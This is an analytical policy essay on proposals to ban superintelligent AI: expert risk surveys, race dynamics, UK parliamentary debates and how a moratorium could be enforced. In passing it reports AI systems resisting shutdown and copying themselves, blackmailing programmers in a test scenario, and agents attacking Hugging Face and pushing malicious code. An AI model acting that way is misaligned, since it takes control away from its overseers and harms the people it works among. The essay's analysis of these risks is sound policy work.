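Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. His best point is that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. If a superintelligence could do all three, putting a responsible government in charge of it would offer much less protection than it does with a bomb.

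Nobody has built such a system, whereas thousands of nuclear warheads exist and could be used today. Browne's comparison is therefore about how bad the outcome could be rather than how likely it is. It also fits a rebellious superintelligence better than an obedient one, which would be a tool for whoever controlled it.

Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He says leading AI scientists are now saying "the opposite", that there is no technical means in sight of controlling a system more intelligent than people. The comparison is inexact, because nobody has a reliable calculation showing that the risk from superintelligence is either large or negligible. The lack of a known method of control is a good reason not to build such a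 system yet, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is.

His claim that luck has helped prevent nuclear war is better supported. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45%. The long peace between nuclear powers is therefore weak evidence that deterrence is safe, and even weaker evidence that a new form of deterrence would work with AI.

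Browne also argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. This shared interest may not be enough, because in the payoff table both states prefer that both be careful, but each is still tempted to race if winning is decisive. Nuclear powers have sometimes overcome this problem, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, but they could count each other's launchers and radars. AI is harder to inspect, and because it is also useful in medicine and business, states would give up more by restricting it.

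### Is the race itself the exaggeration?

American officials and executives often talk as if the race had already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI "wins".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that people linked to the United States almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, at least in public. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from government support and light regulation. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China,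 which is inconsistent with an all-out race.

Moonshot's decision to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro is also weak evidence that the Chinese government doesn't see AI as a decisive weapon, because a country guarding such a weapon would be unlikely to give away its best models. But the government could pursue its plans in secret, and a company may publish its models just to win customers.

Countries can start a real arms race because they wrongly believe they are already in one. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite pictures later showed that it had only a handful, but by then the belief had helped to justify a huge American build-up, which the Soviet Union later matched. If Chinese leaders conclude from American speeches that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they may start racing to develop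 AI even if they had not planned to.

Some warnings about superintelligence could have the same effect. Browne calls it the most powerful weapon the world has ever seen, and also says that nobody could control it. A leader who believes both claims has a reason to stop, but one who believes only the first has a reason to build it first. Campaigners who want to prevent a race need to be at least as persuasive about how hard superintelligence is to control as about its power.

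Talk of a race to superintelligence exaggerates what China is known to be doing. Superintelligence could still bring more than a modest lead, and Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously. They suggest that the United States and China work together on safety research. This might succeed even if broader agreements fail, and it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

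Safety research could also make states more willing to race. In the more dangerous version of the game, each state preferred to be careful as long as the other was. Halving the danger made racing the better choice whatever the other state did. Safety research would still be worth sharing because it would make any race less deadly, but governments would also need ways to check that their rivals weren't using the safer methods to go faster.

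## How far can expert warnings and probability estimates be trusted?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the world had to take the warning seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that he presented it as the agreed view of experts, when experts were deeply divided.

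The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. Surveys and forecasting tournaments do collect numerical estimates, and politicians quote the results.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of those it contacted. In 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15% by AI Impacts' count.

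Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran both surveys, asked about extinction in four ways in 2023. Nearly all respondents answered the question in the first row below, and each also got one of the other three at random.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
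| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI causing either of these within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control AI causing either of these | 661 | 10% | 51% |

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords heard that a majority of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. This was true for only one of the survey's four wordings, where 51% of 661 respondents gave that answer. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the true share could easily be below half. That question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and a majority gave at least 5% on each wording.

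The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question. People often judge a specific story more probable than a general category because it is easier to picture.

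The figure also depends on which average people quote. On the general question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. A campaigner could therefore correctly quote a figure about three times as high as a sceptic's from the same survey.

### Who answered

A low response rate is a problem if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Of the researchers who answered the general question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share for the whole profession would be 7% if all the researchers who ignored the survey would have given less than 10%, and 92% if they would all have given at least 10%.

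The survey's sample is unlikely to be extremely skewed in either direction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation gave the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

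This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers answering the survey in disproportionate numbers. It also suggests that many respondents chose 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", since people who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have calculated a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, however skilled they were at building AI.

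An older survey shows how much the choice of experts can affect the estimate. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies from 549 people. On average, the hundred most-cited AI authors gave an 8% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be existential catastrophe, members of a Greek AI association gave 6%, and people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%. The conference attendees also had the highest response rate, at 65% compared with 10% for the Greek association, and they pulled the overall average up to 18%.

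Event audiences are even more self-selected. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, attendees gave a median risk estimate of about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question, adapted from the AI Impacts survey, asked about "unimpeded" AI, which may also have raised the answers.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, tried to get more careful estimates by holding a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Participants argued in teams for months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts'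 median was 3%, and that of specialists in existential risk was 4.75%.

The way the experts were selected probably raised their estimate. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Everyone also received a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Seeing that list may have moved their own estimates closer to the earlier ones.

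Wording affected the public's estimates even more than researchers'. When the organisers changed how they asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Rewording a question doesn't change people's beliefs that much, so most people have no settled number in mind.

### How the shorter-range predictions turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the next few years, and 38 of those questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts gave what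 happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

Over all 38 questions in the tournament, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The tournament therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the experts were right about extinction too.

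The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress weakens one reason for their low estimate of extinction risk. When asked to suppose that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070, they raised that estimate more than fourfold, but only to about 1%. Most of them evidently expected humanity to survive very capable AI, and nothing since 2022 has tested that expectation.

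More recent forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year were close on most tests. The exception was a hacking test, on which AI did 20 percentage points better than forecasters had expected. But a forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey in April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, it notes, METR had credited a model with just over three hours.

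Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a good reason for governments to prepare for faster progress than the median forecast. That record is much weaker evidence about whether the progress will be deadly. Unlike a forecast of slow progress, which can be proved wrong within three years, a forecast about extinction by 2100 can't be scored for decades, and no one would be alive to score it if extinction occurred.

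### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The panel that made those predictions includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute questions it regularly. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how soon AI will reach that level.

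Experts and superforecasters, who had differed widely over extinction, gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while members of the public gave only 35%.

The estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sound far more alarming. The researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts thought that if organisations carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

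But "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. In the institute's study, the same sum counts only as a "major harm event", and neither threshold is close to extinction. A newspaper that reported "experts see a 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" would mislead nearly all its readers, even though it quoted the study accurately.

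The two panels disagree even after allowing for their different definitions. The institute's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of an event by 2050 gives roughly a 15% chance of one by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to worse outcomes from a single kind of risk. Part of the gap may come from using means rather than medians, but part must come from who was asked.

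Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development seems to have grown. In 2023, 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most hopeful, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, so the real shift may be smaller than it looks.

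### Why a weak estimate is not an estimate of zero

No one can check an estimate of human extinction risk against past cases, the way an insurer can check an estimate of fire risk. The estimates also change with the wording of the question, the people surveyed and the examples given. Building AI takes different skills from judging how governments, armies and companies would respond to a dangerous system. An estimate of 5% is too imprecise for a policymaker to treat as a measurement and compare with 4% for some other threat.

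For that reason, the estimate may be too low as well as too high. Treating the risk as zero would be a worse estimate, because it requires near-certainty that every worried expert is wrong. AI Impacts defends its survey with a similar argument, that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the harm, even if nobody writes the guess down.

Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is high by the standards of ordinary safety regulation. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and negligible only below 1 in a million. Risks in between are acceptable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600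 a year, which is over the upper limit. These limits were written for factories and power stations, not human extinction, but they suggest that a government could accept the superforecasters' estimate and still think the risk deserves work.

The estimates can't justify a particular policy. Whether a policy is justified depends on how much it would lower the risk and what it would cost, and none of these surveys measured either.

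### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts.

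Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about whether safeguards can keep up with future systems. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep pace. For example, he expects people's own AI assistants to block another AI system's attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug, and that a failure would leave no second chance.

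Each argument depends on a premise that the other side would reject. LeCun's assumes that the defenders' AI will be at least as clever as the attackers'. Yampolskiy's assumes that the first serious failure will be fatal, because people don't need perfect software if they can recover from failures. Evidence could bear on both premises, for example data on how quickly people notice and contain the failures of each new generation of models.

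Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. But a more demanding exercise had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for near-term events that would change their minds. The worried group still put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton has suggested that temperament explains much of the difference, and that he has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Temperament probably does influence people's estimates to some extent when there is so little evidence.

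### Who gains from a warning

In 2023, Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, accused some people who warn about AI of self-interest. He argued that certain chief executives would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. The charge is plausible, since a large company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often can't. Warning that a product is powerful can also help advertise it.

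Andreessen has an interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups that would bear the cost of regulation. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who want stricter AI laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. AI companies evidently don't share a single commercial interest in frightening people, or even in regulation.

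Campaigners and researchers have incentives of their own. ControlAI, a London group that wants superintelligence prohibited, briefs MPs and peers and asks them to sign its statements. It would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small. Many AI safety researchers depend on grants from donors who already believe in the danger, and their critics also seek grants and sell books. When an MP repeats a campaign's figure, the figure is worth tracing to its source, as the 10% claim in the Lords shows.

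A better test than motive is whether people act on their warnings when it costs them something.

### Warnings that cost something

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted either step.

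In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay. If the estimate is right, the time gained does very little to make the world safer, although security work done during the delay might still help.

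The estimate measures how much the delay helped everyone else, not how much it hurt Anthropic, so it doesn't settle whether the delay was marketing. Six weeks could be a serious setback for a company racing its rivals, but if its researchers and chips stay busy with other work, the harm may be as modest as the benefit. The pause on releases is better evidence of sincerity, because a company can't earn money from a model it doesn't sell.

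Cynics about Anthropic's pause can cite a precedent. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because of the risk of misuse. The decision brought OpenAI enormous publicity, and nine months later it released the model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a product can be sincere, good for publicity and unnecessary at the same time. How long Anthropic maintains its pause while competitors release their own models will be more informative than the announcement.

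An employee who resigns usually gives up more than a company that delays. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon also said that senior staff were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. If so, the companies' public statements understate what their staff believe rather than exaggerate it.

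Others spoke up within days. Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

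Some estimates were higher still, but they don't all measure the same thing. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If that condition is left out, the 70% figure sounds like a prediction of what will happen.

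These statements are strong evidence that the fear inside the companies is real, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because the speakers read the same arguments, work with one another and were all responding to one resignation. Colleagues who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it, and journalists have little reason to interview them.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

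Security agencies don't sell AI models or raise money from investors. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, raised the possibility of AI escaping human control in an October 2025 speech. In the same speech, he acknowledged the risk of hype and described himself as broadly optimistic about technology. He said that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

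The charge that such warnings are marketing doesn't fit McCallum or the head of MI6, who has since given a similar warning. Agencies compete for budgets, but MI5 could already cite terrorism and hostile states to justify its funding, and McCallum spent far more of his speech on those. He also acknowledged that the subject attracts scaremongering, which makes his warning more credible because someone seeking money would be unlikely to volunteer that.

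However, neither agency has published evidence for its view, so outsiders can't tell whether it rests on secret intelligence or on public research. AISI also has no product to sell, and it publishes its findings. When it reports that a model used fake identities to push malicious code, or broke into a hardened network in every completed run, other researchers can examine the method and dispute the conclusion, which they can't do with a speech or a probability of extinction.

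## What have MPs and peers argued?

Nearly everyone who speaks about superintelligence in Parliament thinks it could be dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether countries would agree to stop building it and whether anyone could enforce the agreement.

### What the debates can do

In a short debate in the House of Lords, a peer puts a question to the government, other peers speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies. An oral question is similar but lasts only about ten minutes. In a Westminster Hall debate, a minister replies to MPs, but nobody can call a vote on the subject, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. A committee of MPs chooses the subjects of backbench debates, which can take place in the main chamber and end in a vote, though the result doesn't bind ministers. A private member's bill, introduced by an MP or peer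 outside the government, can change the law, but few do so without the government's help.

| Date | House and type | Subject | Secured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Commons, Westminster Hall | AI safety | Iqbal Mohamed, independent |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords, short debate | Keeping advanced AI controllable | Lord Fairfax, Conservative |
| 26 January 2026 | Lords, oral question | Regulating superintelligence | Lord Hunt, Labour |
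| 29 January 2026 | Lords, short debate | An international moratorium | Lord Hunt, Labour |
| 3 February 2026 | Lords, oral question | When superintelligence will arrive | Baroness Berger, Labour |
| 4 June 2026 | Lords, short debate | A cross-sector AI bill | Lord Holmes, Conservative |
| 19 November 2026 | Commons, backbench debate | Risks of advanced AI | Ben Lake, Plaid Cymru |

Another Commons debate, announced for 26 October, probably didn't take place, at least in the main chamber. That afternoon Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake would speak in the evening. But UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) listed other business in the chamber until 7pm, chiefly a bill on unsafe cladding. Three weeks later, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced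 AI*, Lake described his November debate as the first in the chamber on that subject, which suggests he hadn't led one there in October.

### The case for a moratorium

Lord Fairfax made the most direct demands. In a debate on 8 January, he asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He thought there might be only five years left to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), feared there could be less time.

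Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, asked for an international moratorium. He argued AI companies can't be expected to slow down on their own, because each feels forced to keep up. Governments face similar pressure, but he thought none of them, including those in Washington and Beijing, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. He also told peers that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. That condition is hard to meet, and a company that expects others to continue can promise to stop without much risk of having to do so.

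Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, conceded more than most supporters of a moratorium when he said in the 29 January debate that one would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but that there was no choice (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His argument shows why people might badly want a moratorium, but it doesn't show that one would work.

Another Liberal Democrat, Lord Clement-Jones, argued in January that ordinary regulation isn't enough. The government prefers to regulate most AI where it is used, so a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees it in banks. Clement-Jones objected that nobody could regulate the use of a system cleverer than the regulator. The incidents of summer 2026 gave him a better argument. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing, so no regulator of hospitals or banks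 could have stepped in. This is a strong reason to regulate development as well as use, though that could mean inspections and licences without a ban.

Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, said the government's approach resembled its slow response to social media. She wanted Britain to seek verifiable commitments from every major country that develops AI, and suggested starting with the Commonwealth.

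The Bishop of Hereford quoted René Descartes's remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices, though he credited it to Thomas Aquinas. The bishop argued that people make good decisions through wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that a moratorium should last until machines have these virtues and people can shut them down safely. This is close to Bostrom's point that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. But the bishop's moratorium might never end, because it is hard to imagine how engineers could test a machine for love, although they could test whether a shutdown switch works.

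The bishop also mentioned systems that had threatened to blackmail their programmers, and Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, gave a similar example on 8 January. Anthropic did see this behaviour, but in a fictional scenario it had written for a test.

Lake argued in the Commons in December that a prohibition would have to be global and include the United States and China. He thought recent AI summits had put growth ahead of safety, and asked Britain to bring the AI powers together as it had at Bletchley Park in 2023. By November he was also asking for binding rules on the most powerful systems and wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international cooperation, according to Davies.

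### Regulation without a moratorium

Ten peers spoke on 29 January, not counting the minister, and five of them supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought one would be highly desirable but saw no prospect of it while Donald Trump was president. She preferred steps that Britain could take alone, such as requiring researchers to tell the government what they are working on and making companies' use of AI subject to audit. When Goldsmith asked in September what talks the government was holding on superintelligence, the answer published by UK Parliament mentioned shared research but no negotiations on a ban.

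Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor and crossbencher, called a moratorium unenforceable. He said he had reached this view after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, but he didn't explain the reasoning in his four-minute speech. He asked the government to consult on compelling companies to open their models to AISI, which depends on voluntary agreements for access. Lord Patel, a doctor, also said moratoriums wouldn't work. He worried about losing medical advances, and wanted Britain to set its own limits and cooperate with countries that already regulate AI, such as South Korea.

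Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, hoped that ministers had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery are so deeply rooted in people. He worried mainly about who would regulate it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was already struggling with its duties under the Online Safety Act, and he saw little chance of an international body able to enforce its decisions.

That last doubt applies to regulation as well as to a moratorium, since a company that dislikes British rules can work elsewhere. But regulation can still do some good when only some developers comply. If three out of five submit their models for testing, testers can find faults in those three models. A moratorium observed by only three may just delay superintelligence, because the other two could still build it.

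Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed a commission of ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to decide what society wants AI to do. She complained on 8 January that AISI studies what models can do but not what they should do. Tarassenko supported the idea.

Other members worried more about overregulation. In June, Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, opposed a single AI regulator, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh them against growth. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, had a more practical reason to leave businesses room to experiment. A company in his Leeds constituency had built an AI version of him to answer constituents' questions. It wrote dating profiles and could be tricked into saying false things when its limits were loose, but tightening them made it barely more useful than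 an ordinary chatbot. He read all the transcripts, found that the AI had created more work, and shut it down.

### Where were the sceptics?

Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, came closest to outright scepticism. On 8 January she said there was a lot of hype about AGI, and that a growing number of experts doubted that large language models would reach it without some kind of physical body. She spent most of her speech on what happens when people depend on systems that can fail. A power cut in Berlin that week had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals, and she pointed out that an AI flood warning would be useless without electricity or data.

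Lord Ranger, a Conservative who co-founded a group for small AI businesses, said on 3 February that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He then asked how those businesses could win more government contracts (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Those dates were close to the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

In December, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued that most of the harms raised in the debate were old ones that AI made quicker and easier to cause. He compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. The comparison works well for fraud and fake pictures, but less well for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they chose their own targets and a car doesn't decide where to go.

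Between December and February, no speaker made Thorstad's argument that a system could be misaligned without seeking total power, or Fearon's argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat countermeasures. MPs and peers therefore heard the warnings in much more detail than the best replies to them.

People who are worried about a subject are more likely to ask for a debate on it, and an MP who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to speak in one. Campaigners also help with speeches. Fairfax, Hunt and Foster all thanked ControlAI for its support, and Mohamed thanked people from PauseAI, another campaign group. This is normal in Parliament, where charities and companies brief members on most subjects. But both factors make the balance of speeches a poor guide to what Parliament as a whole thinks.

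Most speakers in December used their three minutes to discuss existing harms, including sexual deepfakes, scams, chatbots that encourage suicide, and the unpaid use of novelists' work. Few called superintelligence a distraction from these harms, but the speakers' choice of topics seems to reflect what their constituents complain about.

### What they said about defence

Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in December, thought the role of AI in defence was perhaps the most pressing issue. He called it naive at best to think that hostile states would obey international protocols on AI. He said that Britain needed AI to detect cyber and biological threats, and that the war in Ukraine had shown how much AI-guided drones could change fighting.

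His objection is a good one against a treaty that relies on trust, but weaker against one with inspections, which exist because countries expect each other to cheat. A ban on superintelligence also need not stop Britain from buying drones or defending its networks, since armed forces can do both with much less capable systems. Hunt drew the opposite conclusion from the military case, because he thought a country that put AI throughout its forces might lose control of them.

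Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, raised the more immediate concern that Britain would come to depend on foreign systems it could neither inspect nor stop using. She said the Ministry of Defence had awarded Palantir a £240 million contract in the first week of January to support "critical operational decision-making". In her view, AI would escape control, even without suddenly becoming clever, because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible or could intervene in time.

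The strike on the school in Minab seven weeks later strengthened her argument, because outsiders still can't see the records of Maven, which uses Palantir's software. If a British strike went wrong in the same way, ministers would need a contract that gave investigators access to the software's logs. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, had made a similar point in December, when she said any sensible person should worry that armed forces were putting poorly understood models into military hardware.

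### Could anyone enforce a moratorium?

Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives on 29 January, made the fullest case against a one-sided moratorium. He accepted that the danger was serious, but said that North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons even though they need huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it first while Britain was bound by its own moratorium.

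With today's methods, he has the comparison backwards. A frontier training run on 100,000 chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 450,000 British homes use on average. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on a few hundred kilowatts. Iran had been building such a plant inside a mountain for years before Western governments revealed it in 2009.

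Advanced chips are also hard to obtain in secret. Goldsmith pointed out that their makers depend on a scarce supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and that buyers install the chips in massive data centres. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines for the most advanced chips. Governments could track large chip sales, and al-Qaeda would struggle to buy 100,000 chips without anyone noticing.

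It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same as one running models for customers. Inspectors would have to go inside, or the chips would have to report how they are used. Either would expose commercial and military secrets, which the United States and China would both have to accept.

A hidden project could also use fewer chips for longer. A run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 5,000 chips five years. At seven megawatts, the smaller site would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary data centres. If better methods halved the required computing every year, the developers could wait two years and then finish in 15 months, a little over three years in all. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. But they suggest that a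 well-enforced moratorium could delay superintelligence by several years, and that inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects.

Markham's fear about terrorists is more plausible if they steal a superintelligence than if they build one, because a thief needs only the model's weights and enough chips to run it. The risk of theft is a reason for a moratorium on building superintelligence.

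His argument against a ban in Britain alone is stronger. Google could move DeepMind's work from London to California, so Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue while hardly slowing AI development. This is a reason to reject the British ban Fairfax requested, unless it helped persuade other countries, but not the international agreement Hunt requested.

Markham also called superintelligence a "winner-takes-all" contest. Governments that believe this will be strongly tempted to race, as in the payoff table for two rival states. But winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built. Markham partly recognised this, because he wanted heavy spending on research into kill switches, which Britain would then offer to the world. A kill switch in one data centre wouldn't stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, though it could help with less capable agents like those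 of summer 2026.

A limit on the largest training runs therefore looks enforceable among countries that want to enforce it. Neville-Jones's objection, that the American government doesn't want to enforce one, is stronger than Markham's or Tarassenko's.

### Chemical weapons, the ozone layer and embryos

Hunt's best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and which nearly every country has joined. Its inspectors can visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites, much as AI inspectors would have to visit commercial data centres. Syria still used chlorine as a weapon after it joined in 2013, and Britain blames Russia, another member, for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Even so, the members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. They gave up fairly little by doing so, because chemical weapons are of limited use against a well-equipped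 army. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would be giving up far more.

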